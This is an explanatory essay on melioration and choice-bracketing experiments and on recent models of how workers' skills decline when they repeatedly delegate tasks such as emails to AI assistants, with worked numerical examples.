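People may also do better at work than they did in the laboratory. The experimenters deliberately hid the internality, but most adults already know that skills fade without practice. The strong hint roughly halved the melioration index, and reading about deskilling gives a worker something like that hint. Workers also have months to think about their habits and more at stake than a few dollars. They can watch their coworkers too, and Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that people judge such habits more clearly in others because the immediate reward doesn't tempt an observer.

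The nearest everyday parallel in this literature is typing. Sims and colleagues cite a 2003 argument by Yechiam, Erev and others that melioration may lead novice typists to abandon touch typing after training, because looking at the keys works better at first. Their training had given them every reason to know that touch typing would be faster in the end.

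## Do people judge choices one at a time, and does a wider view change them?

The melioration experiments don't show how many choices people had in mind at once. Someone who keeps pressing the quicker key may treat each press as a separate decision, or may think about the whole session and misjudge how the payoffs work. Researchers who study choice bracketing rule out the second possibility by telling participants exactly what every option pays. They can then see whether participants add their options together.

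### Two decisions on one page

The best-known test is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at the same time, and told them to look at both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
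| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
| | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Each of the popular choices makes sense by itself. People tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but they will gamble to avoid a sure loss. But both decisions count, so a student would end up with the sum of the two results. The 73% who chose A and D had a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C, which only 3% chose, offered a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C leaves a student $10 better off in either case, so economists call A and D a dominated pair. When Tversky and Kahneman wrote out the two totals and asked another 86 people to choose between them, all 86 took B and C.

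Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the test in London with a hundredth of the amounts, in pounds. When the choices affected people's pay, 28% chose the dominated pair. With the same amounts but no real payment, 34% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With imaginary amounts a hundred times larger, 54% did. Another group, playing for real money, saw all four possible combinations with the sums already done, and none of them chose the dominated one.

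Rabin and Weizsäcker also gave imaginary problems of this kind to a representative sample of Americans. Writing out the combinations cut dominated choices from 66% to 6% in the original problem and from 40% to 3% in another. In a third, it cut them only from 50% to 29%, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for why so many still chose the worse total.

They also proved that the mistake doesn't depend on Tversky and Kahneman's particular numbers. Suppose someone would give up $15 on average to avoid a gamble when she is ahead, but wouldn't give up $10 to avoid the same gamble when she is behind. If she gets both offers and judges them separately, she gives up $15 to avoid the first gamble and keeps the second. If she had given up $10 to avoid the second and kept the first, she would have faced the same risk with $5 more on average. Only people whose attitude to risk is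 the same at every level of gain and loss can judge gambles separately without ever making this mistake.

Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated from the survey answers that people made about 89% of the decisions narrowly. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk, which is unlikely. People with more education did not make significantly fewer dominated choices.

### Testing for both kinds of bracketing

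Tversky and Kahneman's problem can show that a person failed to bracket broadly, but not that she bracketed narrowly. Someone who picks A and C, for instance, may or may not have added up the options. *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) reports an experiment that could provide evidence against either broad or narrow bracketing.

They gave three tasks to about 100 people each. In the first, people divided tokens between two investments whose payoffs depended on the roll of a die. In the second, they divided money between two strangers. In the third, they bought imaginary apples and oranges, which the experimenters converted into pay by a formula:

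pay = $0.40 × (√apples + √oranges)²

Everyone made five decisions. Some decisions had two parts, on separate sheets of paper, and only the total across both parts mattered.

In the fruit task, judging each part separately lowers earnings. The formula rewards a balanced basket. In one decision, the budget for the first part buys ten pieces of fruit, with apples and oranges priced the same. The budget for the second part is 24 tokens, with apples at 3 tokens and oranges at 2. A narrow bracketer balances each basket separately. She buys 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first part and 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second, for a total of 9 apples and 11 oranges, and earns $15.96. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first part and only oranges in the second, where they are cheaper. She ends up with 10 apples and 12 oranges and earns $17.56.

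The investment and sharing tasks had no right answer, because people differ in how they feel about risk and fairness, so Ellis and Freeman looked for consistency instead. The same part appeared in more than one decision, sometimes alone and sometimes paired with a different part. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way each time, whatever her tastes. A broad bracketer may choose differently, but she should never choose a total when another available total offers more of everything.

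Allowing for two small slips per person, 40–43% of people were consistent with narrow bracketing across all their choices, depending on the task, and 0–16% with broad bracketing. The first range may sound low, but the test is strict. In the investment and sharing tasks, someone choosing at random would have had at most a 0.001% chance of passing it with one slip. Ellis and Freeman then asked which description fitted each person best, with a penalty for descriptions loose enough to fit almost anything. Narrow bracketing came out best for 74% of people, broad bracketing for 13% and something in between for 6%. Ellis and Freeman (2023), an earlier version of the paper with nearly identical totals, gives the breakdown by task:

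| Best description | Investments | Sharing | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing | 78% | 75% | 67% |
| Broad bracketing | 2% | 10% | 27% |
| In between | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| None of these | 13% | 9% | 1% |

The in-between category deserves a closer look, because it resembles the weight μ in the melioration model. A partial bracketer gives a weight α to the value of each part alone and 1 − α to the value of the total:

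α × [u(part 1) + u(part 2)] + (1 − α) × u(part 1 + part 2)

A person with α = 1 brackets narrowly, and a person with α = 0 brackets broadly. Ellis and Freeman could estimate α for each person in the fruit task, where 64% of people fell in the range that includes 1 and 24% in the range that includes 0. Nobody's best-fitting α was between 0.25 and 0.71. A group average would suggest that people take the other part half into account, but hardly anyone did.

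Narrow bracketers in the fruit task earned on average $1.34 less per two-part decision than broad bracketers. In the sharing task, all the broad bracketers gave one stranger $14 and the other $2 in one part of a decision. In the other part, they gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each received $14 in total. Someone who saw only the first part would have thought them unfair. It is similarly difficult to judge a worker's reliance on AI from one delegated email.

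Many people still choose part by part after looking at both parts of a decision. Ellis and Freeman ran an online version of the investment task with 200 people. They told some of them to examine both parts before choosing, and showed some the two parts side by side on the screen. Neither change had a measurable effect on choices, and only two of the 200 bracketed broadly. In the version with separate tabs, 28 people opened both parts of both two-part decisions before settling on anything, and 21 of them still bracketed narrowly. In an online version of the fruit task, 16 people used a calculator to work out the pay for at least one combined basket. Nine of them still bracketed narrowly, and three bracketed broadly.

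### When separate judgment makes no difference

Gambles and imaginary fruit are a long way from office work. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, used a paid task, and they also worked out when an experiment can detect bracketing at all. It cannot if a person's preferences are additive, meaning that two bundles together are worth exactly the sum of what each is worth separately:

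U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y)

To detect narrow bracketing, an experimenter needs tasks that become more unpleasant the more of them a person does. Someone who will always do one more task for a dollar, however many she has already done, makes the same choices whether she considers her tasks one by one or all together. Her bracketing does not make her worse off, and the experimenter cannot detect it from her choices.

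Fallucchi and Kaufmann paid online workers to decode strings of twelve letters into numbers, changing the code each time so that practice would help less. They then asked each worker for the smallest extra payment they would accept to decode 15 more strings. One group chose between totals, such as 15 strings for $6 or 30 strings for a larger sum. Another group faced the same totals but chose between no extra strings and 15 extra ones, with a statement at the top of the page that they had to decode 15 strings in any case.

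In one comparison, workers who saw the totals wanted $2.88 on average for the additional 15 strings, and workers who saw the 15 strings as extras wanted $2.07. Across the comparisons, workers who saw the strings as extras wanted 13% to 28% less. A third group was offered 15 extra strings but had no compulsory ones, and they wanted $2.31. So people who already had 15 strings to do asked for no more than people who had none, as if the compulsory work would not tire them.

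Saving mental effort is a poor explanation for narrow bracketing here, because broad bracketing required only adding 15 to 15 and one small payment to another. When Fallucchi and Kaufmann described the additional strings as coming "after" the compulsory ones, the average payment people demanded rose from $2.70 to $2.96 in one comparison. They expected an increase, but the evidence that the wording had any effect was weak.

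The condition about additive preferences also applies to AI use. If a delegated email were always worth 12 points to the office worker and an unaided one always 8, she could judge each email separately and still reach the best overall pattern, which is delegating everything. Narrow bracketing can harm her only when delegating one email changes what the others are worth. A researcher who studied AI users on tasks without such a connection would correctly find that narrow bracketing does no harm on those tasks.

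### How bracketing differs from melioration

Bracketing is about which choices a person considers together, while melioration is a response to payoffs she has already experienced. The two often occur together, but a person can do either without the other.

Tversky and Kahneman's students bracketed narrowly but did not meliorate, because they answered once, from a written description, and had no earlier payoffs to respond to. The same is true of a worker who reads about a new assistant and decides from the description to use it on the email in front of her.

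The reverse case can arise in the earlier example where the assistant's lead grows, with a delegated email yielding 10 − 4x points and an unaided one 8 − 6x. Suppose the averaging window is 200 emails and a worker delegates everything, which earns her 6 points per email. She starts considering her emails a week at a time, 50 together, and writes every email herself for one week. Her skill has hardly begun to recover, so she averages about 2.7 points per email that week. Comparing this with her usual 6, she goes back to the assistant, although never delegating would eventually have earned her 8. She considered 50 choices together and still meliorated, because she chose by recent payoffs and her trial was short compared with the averaging window.

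The high rates of narrow bracketing therefore make one route to melioration more plausible, but they are not evidence that people meliorate with AI. Even that inference needs care, because the people in Ellis and Freeman's experiment saw both parts of a decision at once, while a worker gets her emails one after another over months. Ellis and Freeman point out that people can make additional mistakes when choices come in sequence. They may consider their past choices but not their future ones, or the reverse, or they may look ahead only a few steps. For example, a worker may know that she delegated 30 emails last week but not consider the next 30 when she decides whether to delegate another.

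### Showing people the total

If people make mistakes because they don't add up their choices, someone else could add them up for them. Doing so removed the mistake completely in Rabin and Weizsäcker's lab experiment, but Ellis and Freeman only put the parts side by side, which had almost no effect. *Is broad bracketing always better?* (Webb and Shu, 2017) helps explain the difference.

In the first study, 144 people chose between a sure amount of money and a small gamble played many times. For example, they could take $3 for certain or play a gamble 90 times, with a 10% chance of winning 75 cents and a 90% chance of losing one cent each time, which comes to about $6 on average. Sometimes people read a description like this one, and sometimes they saw a chart of how likely each final total was. They took the favorable gambles 34% of the time with the description and 72% of the time with the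 chart. They also took fewer bad gambles when they saw the chart. The rate fell from 42% to 8% for gambles that lose money on average, and from 43% to 11% for gambles with only losses.

In the second study, Webb and Shu separated two possible effects of such a chart, reminding people that the gamble repeats and giving them a total they would not have worked out. One group read the description, another saw the chart of totals, and a third read the description above a picture that showed each play as a block of colored dots.

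| Share choosing the gamble | Description | Description and picture of every play | Chart of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable on average | 63% | 53% | 78% |
| Unfavorable on average | 42% | 45% | 12% |
| Losses only | 37% | 41% | 10% |

The picture showed every play, using up to 120 blocks of dots, but it made no significant difference to people's choices compared with the description alone. The chart of totals improved choices for all three kinds of gamble.

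These are large effects, but Webb and Shu's participants had an easier problem than an AI user has. They chose once for the whole series, so nobody had to stick to a decision. The odds were also the same on every play, whatever a person had chosen before, so the gambles involved nothing like an internality.

### Making people choose several at a time

Another way to widen the bracket is to have people make several decisions together. A 1997 experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters seemed to show that this works. Participants could invest in the same favorable gamble in each of 12 rounds, and those who had to decide for three rounds at a time invested more. But they also received their results as one sum for the three rounds, so either the grouped decisions or the grouped results could explain the difference.

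Moher and Koehler (2010), in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, separately varied how participants saw their decisions and their results. Some participants decided one round at a time, and others saw three rounds on the screen together. Within each group, some also saw their total earnings for every three rounds. With 12 identical gambles and 80 participants, showing three rounds together raised investment. The reported test statistic implies that this accounted for about a tenth of the variation among participants. Showing total earnings had no effect.

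Small changes to the task removed the benefit. When the chance of winning varied slightly between rounds, from 30% to 37%, grouping the decisions had no overall effect, and summing the results even lowered investment among people who decided in threes. Moher and Koehler suggest that people facing three identical gambles, each with a one-in-three chance of winning, can easily expect one win and two losses, and that even slight variety disrupts this shortcut. They then had people choose between a sure $60 and a gamble worth a little more on average, rather than decide how much to invest. Neither grouping the decisions nor summing the results changed how often people gambled overall, whether the amounts stayed the same or varied between choices.

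Handing over emails most closely resembles this last version, because each email differs a little from the one before and the worker either delegates it or doesn't. If slightly different odds are enough to make people treat gambles separately, emails from different clients about different problems probably have an even stronger effect. Asking a worker to decide about her morning's emails in one batch may therefore achieve little unless she also sees the combined result of those decisions. However, Moher and Koehler measured willingness to take risks, and batching might work differently when the harm is a loss of skill.

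### What a usage summary would need to contain

The obvious way to give users of an AI assistant a wider view is a usage summary, like the screen-time reports on phones. None of the bracketing experiments above involved an AI assistant, so they apply to usage summaries only by analogy, but the analogy still helps distinguish better summaries from worse ones.

A message such as "you delegated 38 of your 40 emails this week" resembles Webb and Shu's picture of every play. It makes the number of choices vivid but doesn't show their combined result, and that kind of display didn't help in the gambling study. The message could help more if a worker already believes that heavy delegation harms her writing but has lost count of how often she delegates.

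A summary of combined results would be harder to produce. Webb and Shu could calculate their charts exactly because they had written the gambles, and the email example has totals only because its payoffs are invented. A real assistant can record requests and estimate the minutes saved, but it has no direct measure of how well the worker would now write without it, especially if she never writes without it.

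The easiest summary to produce, such as "You saved nine hours this month", could do harm. It adds up the benefits of delegating but leaves out the internality, which is the effect on the worker's own later performance. A worker who considers all her emails together in this way might delegate everything at once, when she would otherwise have drifted into overreliance slowly. A useful summary would show the time saved beside some measure of unaided performance, such as the result of an occasional email written without help.

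### The case for narrow goals

Read and colleagues held that narrower bracketing sometimes leads to better decisions, and self-control is the clearest case. Seeing the total may tell the worker how much to delegate, but she still has to follow through when a difficult email arrives. Koch and Nafziger, in *Motivational Goal Bracketing*, analyze a person who gives too much weight to the present and sets goals to restrain herself. A goal motivates her because falling short is painful. If she sets one broad goal for two tasks, good work on one can make up for poor work on the other. This protects her against bad luck, but it also gives her an excuse to work less hard that separate goals would not give her.

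A worker who wants to delegate no more than a quarter of her 40 weekly emails has a budget of ten. On Monday she can delegate all eight of that day's emails and tell herself that she will write the rest of the week's. She then has two left, and keeping to the budget depends on four days of resolve she hasn't yet shown. A limit of two emails a day allows the same weekly total, but she can't put off the effort until later in the week.

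Nafziger and Koch's *Motivational Goal Bracketing: An Experiment* tested the idea online with a paid task that people could spread over a week. Some participants set a goal for each day and others set one for the whole week. Nobody enforced the goals. People with daily goals aimed higher in total and did more work, as the theory predicts.

Splitting a commitment into smaller parts can also make people more willing to take it on. According to HerMoney, a personal-finance site, researchers offered new users of a savings app a recurring deposit of $5 a day, $35 a week or $150 a month, and about four times as many signed up for the daily deposit as for the monthly one. The three options add up to nearly the same amount over time. The same willingness can hurt people, because a small daily loss of practice is just as easy to accept.

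Narrow goals help only if they discourage overreliance, and many of the goals people already have at work encourage it. If a worker aims to clear her inbox by noon, the assistant is the quickest way to do it. She would do better to take the broad view first and decide how much of her own writing she wants to keep up over the year, then turn that into a small daily goal, such as drafting the hardest reply herself. Setting the goal in advance may also help. In an online experiment by Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger, people worked more if they had set their goal a few days before the task than if they set it at the start, even though they revised their goals in the meantime.

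## What do models of repeated delegation to AI predict?

In the email examples so far, delegating a given share of emails always led to the same payoffs. In 2026, several groups of researchers published models in which skill and delegation affect each other over time. These models are mathematical arguments about what would happen if people and AI tools behaved in certain ways, not observations of AI users. They help identify which assumptions matter most.

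*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents the model closest to melioration. In it, a learner faces a long series of similar tasks, does some herself and delegates the rest to an AI.

### Two equations

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the learner at any moment. Her skill, θ, determines her unaided performance, with 1 being the best possible. Her delegation level, p, is the share of tasks she gives to the AI. The AI has a fixed skill, θₐ. The model scores each piece of work by its loss, which is the squared distance from perfect skill, so her own work has a loss of (1 − θ)² and the AI's has a loss of (1 − θₐ)². In normalized form, the equations are

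dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The first equation describes how her skill changes. The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice, which is faster when she does more of the tasks herself and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ represents decay, which is faster when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. Δ sets how strong decay is relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and makes it change more slowly near either end. Zero skill is the level she would drift to without any practice, so it needn't mean total incompetence.

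The second equation describes how the learner's delegation changes. The bracketed term is her current loss minus the AI's, so she delegates more when the AI's work is better than hers and less when it is worse. κ sets how quickly she adjusts, and p(1 − p) keeps the share she delegates between 0 and 1.

This second equation is in substance Herrnstein and Vaughan's melioration rule, with the quality of the AI's work and of the learner's own as the two payoffs. The internality, here the effect of delegating on her later skill, appears only in the first equation, which plays no part in her decision. Huang and Vishnoi describe reliance that responds to performance feedback. They don't use the word "melioration" or cite Herrnstein, and they seem to have reached the rule independently.

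Unlike a real learner, the learner in the model always knows how good her unaided work currently is, even when she does almost none. Huang and Vishnoi also tried a version in which she misjudges the AI, and found that dependence becomes more likely when she overestimates it and less likely when she underestimates it.

As she delegates more, her own work gets worse while the AI's stays equally good. The AI's advantage therefore grows, as in the second email example.

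### Two places to end up

Suppose first that the learner always delegates the same share of her tasks. Her skill then settles at a single level, wherever it started:

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a tenth of her tasks ends up with a skill of 0.82. Someone who delegates a quarter ends up at 0.6, and someone who delegates half ends up at 0.33.

The picture changes when delegation responds to performance. There are now two stable outcomes. In one, the learner reaches full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. Between them is a balance point, which mathematicians call a saddle, at

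θ = θₐ, p = (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

At the saddle, the learner is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and she practices just enough to maintain her skill. Almost any small disturbance upsets this balance. If her skill slips slightly, the AI looks better, so she delegates more, practices less and slips further. If her skill improves slightly, she delegates less, practices more and keeps improving.

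A curve through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to dependence. Huang and Vishnoi proved that this boundary never falls as skill increases, so a more skilled person can delegate at least as much as a less skilled one and still recover.

Their default settings are an AI skill of 0.5, a decay strength of 2 and an adaptation speed of 3, which put the saddle at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. Consider a learner who starts with a skill of 0.3 and delegates 60% of her tasks. Her rates of change are

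skill: 0.3 × 0.7 × [0.4 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.3] = −0.017

delegation: 3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × [0.7² − 0.5²] = +0.173

The learner's skill is falling slowly while her delegation to the AI is rising fast. Nothing in the equations will reverse either trend, so she remains dependent on the AI. The table compares her with two other learners who use the same AI.

| Learner | Starting skill | Starting delegation | Change in skill | Change in delegation | Highest delegation from which she would recover | Outcome |
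|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.3 | 60% | −0.017 | +0.173 | about 15% | Dependence |
| Beth | 0.7 | 10% | +0.027 | −0.043 | about 53% | Full skill |
| Carol | 0.6 | 70% | −0.173 | −0.057 | about 43% | Dependence |

The rates are per unit of model time, which has no fixed length in days or weeks.

Carol starts out better than the AI, notices this and correctly begins to delegate less. But she still practices so little that her skill falls below the AI's before she has reduced her delegation enough. Because the AI is now better than she is, she starts delegating more again.

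### Worse off than what?

Ana's work gets better as she delegates more. Her average loss is 0.49 before she has the AI, 0.35 when she delegates 60% of her tasks, and 0.25, the same as the AI's, when she delegates everything. She is worse off only compared with how good she would have become by practicing without the AI. She would have overtaken it after about 1.4 units of time, and her loss would eventually have approached zero.

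Huang and Vishnoi proved that this pattern is general in their model. If someone starts out less skilled than the AI and delegates some of her tasks, her work will be worse from some point on than it would have been without AI. The gap is permanent if she is heading for dependence, but it shrinks toward zero if she is heading for full skill, because she reaches the same skill level she would have reached without AI, only more slowly.

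Carol ends up worse than she started, with a loss of 0.25 once the AI does all her work, compared with 0.16 unaided at the beginning. The model therefore contains two different kinds of harm. Carol could discover hers by comparing her present work with her past work, but Ana could not, because she would see steady improvement.

### Why a better AI makes dependence more likely

If Beth's AI has a skill of 0.8 instead of 0.5, she still starts with a skill of 0.7 and initially delegates 10% of her tasks. But the AI is now better than she is, so she delegates more over time. Her skill also rises at first, because she still does most of the work. It peaks at roughly 0.75, below the AI's 0.8, because by then she delegates too much to keep improving. She then gradually becomes dependent on the AI.

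The saddle has moved to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of only 11%. Huang and Vishnoi proved that a better AI never raises the boundary at any skill level. They also proved that as the AI improves, the boundary eventually falls below every possible starting point, so in the model a good enough AI will lead any learner with less than perfect skill into overreliance, however little she delegates at first.

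In another version of the model, the AI improves while the learner uses it. The boundary then moves down over time, so a person who was safely below it last year can now be above it without having changed her habits.

But a better AI also makes dependence less harmful to output. Beth's work ends up with a loss of 0.04, compared with 0.09 when she started. The output she gives up is only the difference between the AI's work and the near-perfect work she might eventually have done herself. If the AI is excellent, that difference is small, and most of the harm lies in what she can no longer do without it.

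### Putting a price on the internality

Huang and Vishnoi also model three ways to make dependence less likely. The most relevant one adds a constant, λ, to the AI's loss in the delegation rule:

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)² − λ]

The AI's work is as good as before, but the learner values each delegated task at λ less than its visible quality suggests. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that λ could stand for self-control, training that rewards practice, or an institution that makes unnecessary delegation inconvenient. In effect, λ makes her consider now a harm that she would otherwise ignore until later. The weight μ in the caviar example had a similar effect, but it multiplied the actual later effect of a choice, whereas λ stays the same however much harm the next delegation does.

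For example, a learner with a skill of 0.4 might delegate 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Her loss is 0.36, which is 0.11 higher than the AI's loss of 0.25. With no charge for delegating, she becomes dependent on the AI, but a charge of 0.11 offsets the difference and she reaches full skill.

The same approach fails for Ana. The AI leads her by 0.24, but a charge of 0.24 only removes her reason to delegate more. She keeps delegating 60% of her tasks, her skill keeps falling, and the AI's lead soon exceeds the charge. A charge of 0.39 would work because it makes her cut back quickly enough to start learning again. In this model, a person who already relies heavily on AI therefore needs a correction larger than the AI's current advantage. Someone setting λ for herself would also need some idea of how fast her skill decays, and meliorators may well not know this.

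The second intervention makes learners cut back on AI use faster whenever their own work beats the AI's. This widens the range of starting points that lead to full skill, but it can only help people like Carol, who start out better than the AI. Ana never sees her own work beat the AI's, so the intervention doesn't affect her.

In the third, a teacher sometimes detects AI work and marks it down, raising its loss from (1 − θₐ)² to 1 − θₐ. If the AI's skill θₐ is 0.5, the penalty adds only 0.25 to the loss even when the teacher always detects AI work, which is too little to keep Ana from overrelying on AI. The penalty also shrinks as θₐ approaches 1.

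### Losing skill with open eyes

People in Huang and Vishnoi's model drift into dependence because they look only at current performance. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, asked what would happen if whoever decides how much AI to use foresaw the whole decline in skill. In their model, a worker with skill S does a share u of her work with AI, and

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

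dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

The first part of output is the work the decision-maker does herself. In the second part, α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and βS is the contribution that depends on her judgment. The γ term makes each further increase in AI use add less, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. S̄ is her highest possible skill, and κ is now the rate at which skill builds and fades. She chooses u to maximize total output over time, with future output discounted at rate δ.

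Suppose that α, β, γ and S̄ all equal 1 and κ is 0.3 per year, so a worker who stops using AI recovers half her lost skill in about 2.3 years. The table shows the results of four ways of deciding. The last column gives the total value of the worker's output, discounted at 10% a year.

| Who decides | Share of work done with AI | Output at first | Output in the end | Total value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
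| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| A worker who looks ahead (δ = 0.10) | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| A manager with a three-year horizon (δ = 0.33) | 0.26 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 9.97 |
| A worker who ignores the future | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

The worker who looks ahead knows that her output will eventually settle slightly below where it began. She uses the AI anyway because she values the roughly seven years of higher output more than the small permanent loss afterward. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. It requires only a preference for having things sooner, not melioration or any mistake. In this version of the model, where β = 1, steady-state loss disappears as the discount rate approaches zero.

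By her own standards, this worker has not relied on AI too much. Caosun and Aral prove that a worker who chooses her own level of use in this way can never end up worse off overall than without AI, since she could always have chosen not to use it. They use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where she does end up worse off overall. In their model, this happens when someone else decides how much she uses AI, such as a manager who will have left before the damage shows, or when the employer ignores the value of her skill to her outside the job. In one of their examples, a manager with a three-year horizon has the worker use AI for 26% of her work, while a worker planning for ten years would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, her skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

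The last row of the table shows a worker who meliorates. She falls into the trap even without a manager, because she acts like a manager who gives no weight to the future. Her output starts higher than anyone else's and ends lowest.

A fall in unaided performance is therefore weak evidence of melioration, because the second and fourth workers both lose skill, but the loss was worth it only to the second. Caosun and Aral argue that raising awareness of skill loss doesn't prevent it, because a fully informed decision-maker may still accept it. This is true of the second worker, whose loss doesn't need to be prevented, but the fourth might change her behavior a great deal if she understood what was happening.

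The decline can also take a long time to affect output. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In its baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when too few juniors have become seniors to do the work that AI can't. The loss is 1.5% in 2035 and 9% by 2050.

### Do the two outcomes require short-sightedness?

Caosun and Aral also describe a case with two outcomes, much like Huang and Vishnoi's. Workers who start above a certain skill level reach their full potential, while those who start below it lose all their skill. They present this as the result of optimal, forward-looking choice, which would mean that path dependence can arise without melioration.

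Caosun and Aral's numerical example, which uses a maximum skill of 5 and a discount rate of 10%, doesn't support that. A worker with no skill who delegates everything to the AI produces 1.5 a year, for a total value of 15. If she never used the AI and learned the job instead, the total would be 25, so a worker who looked ahead would not choose full delegation over learning. The threshold they report, a skill of about 1.67, is exactly the one that follows if workers ignore the future completely, which makes the example a case of melioration. A similar split may still be possible among people who look ahead but are very impatient. These figures come from the April 2026 version of the paper, which Catrinescu says Caosun and Aral have since revised.

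*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which people choose between working alone and working with AI, and tend to copy whoever currently gets the higher payoff. Working alone builds skill and using AI erodes it. AI work also loses value as more people use AI, because their output becomes more alike. If skill loss has a stronger effect than this crowding, the population can settle at either low AI use and high skill or high AI use and low skill.

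A population switches to AI more easily than it switches back. In the simplest version of the model, where a fully skilled person working alone gets a benefit of 1, a population that mostly works alone switches to AI once the benefit of using it rises to about 0.93. People switch back only if that benefit then falls to about 0.33. The two thresholds are much closer, at 0.96 and 0.79, in a version where individuals keep the same way of working long enough for their skills to diverge. Those who still work alone stay skilled, so working alone remains worthwhile for them, but the population divides into experts and people who depend on AI.

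This model adds copying to melioration. People follow current payoffs, and copying can make their choices worse because a beginner may imitate an expert who works alone, or an expert may imitate a beginner who uses AI, when that choice doesn't suit the imitator's skill. Frigerio and colleagues did not test whether the two outcomes would still occur if people looked ahead.

### When better AI lowers productivity

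*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models the effort a person puts into a task instead of the share of tasks she delegates. She works until further effort isn't worth it. The AI's help gets her to that point with less effort, so when the AI improves, she mostly works less and the result is about as good as before. Her skill tends to grow with effort and to decay at a constant rate.

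At any skill level, a better AI never lowers output. But people put in less effort with a better AI, so more of them end up with low skill, and average productivity can fall in the long run. This happens only when skill decays quickly enough and the AI affects skill more than it affects output. Aouad and colleagues expect this decline for advanced or recently learned skills, such as using a new programming library, and think it unlikely for basic skills that people hardly forget.

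Aouad and colleagues assume in their main model that people care only about the present, but they report that the paradox also occurs when people look ahead. The paradox, like steady-state loss, can therefore occur without melioration.

They found a second paradox, which doesn't involve skill. Suppose the AI sometimes fails, and the person must decide how hard to work before she knows whether it will. If the AI gets better when it works but fails just as often, she may cut her effort so much that her average output drops. A fall in the quality of AI-assisted work could come from this alone, without any internality or loss of ability.

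*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest contrast between short-sighted and far-sighted delegation. The worker in its model has either low or high skill and meets three kinds of task. On a task that could teach her something, a low-skilled worker earns 15 points if she delegates it and 10 if she does it herself, but doing it gives her a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. On a repetitive task, she earns 14 by delegating it and 9 by doing it herself, with only a 5% chance of improving. Novel tasks, the third kind, are worth 100 points to a highly skilled worker and 1 to anyone who gives them to the AI.

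The AI's immediate lead over the worker is 5 points on both training tasks and repetitive ones, so a worker who compared only the points available now would delegate both. Yang and colleagues calculated that a worker who looks ahead should do the training tasks herself and delegate the repetitive ones. Neither the AI's immediate lead nor a cap on the total number of delegated tasks would show her which tasks to keep.

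### Would the learner ever have overtaken the AI?

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, anyone who keeps practicing without AI approaches perfect skill, while the AI usually stays at a fixed level below it. The long-run loss in output depends on these assumptions. If a learner's ceiling were below the AI's skill, full delegation would give her better results than she could achieve alone, and the model would show only that her unaided performance declines. Whether relying on the AI is a mistake would then depend on what she wants from the skill besides better results.

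This assumption is plausible for a junior lawyer using a mediocre drafting tool but much less so for someone doing arithmetic, and it becomes less plausible for more kinds of work as AI improves. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption, that highly skilled people can solve valuable novel problems that AI can't.

Skill can still be worth keeping when the AI is better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models workers who are less capable than the AI whenever it functions, but who must work unaided when it fails or meets a case it can't handle. An employer may therefore accept lower output now to keep workers in practice. This reason for preserving skill is more modest than the hope of overtaking the AI but more robust, since it requires only that the AI isn't perfectly reliable. It weakens as failures become rarer, although Singh and colleagues note that a system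 that fails occasionally may be the best one for keeping workers in practice. An individual user's reason to preserve her skill similarly depends on how often she will have to work without the assistant and how much it will matter when she does.

### Does delegation teach nothing?

The basic equations assume that the learner learns nothing from a delegated task, but people can study what an AI produces. Huang and Vishnoi tried a version in which delegation pulls the learner's skill toward the AI's. Dependence was still a stable outcome, but a milder one. With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, a learner who delegates everything keeps a skill of 0.25 if learning from the AI is as strong as decay, and 0.375 if it is three times as strong. Her skill stays below the AI's as long as there is any decay.

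Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model leaves out tools that build skill. It also omits new skills that workers might develop by using AI, such as designing systems or checking the AI's output. If these skills are useful and lasting, a worker could lose one ability and still be better off overall.

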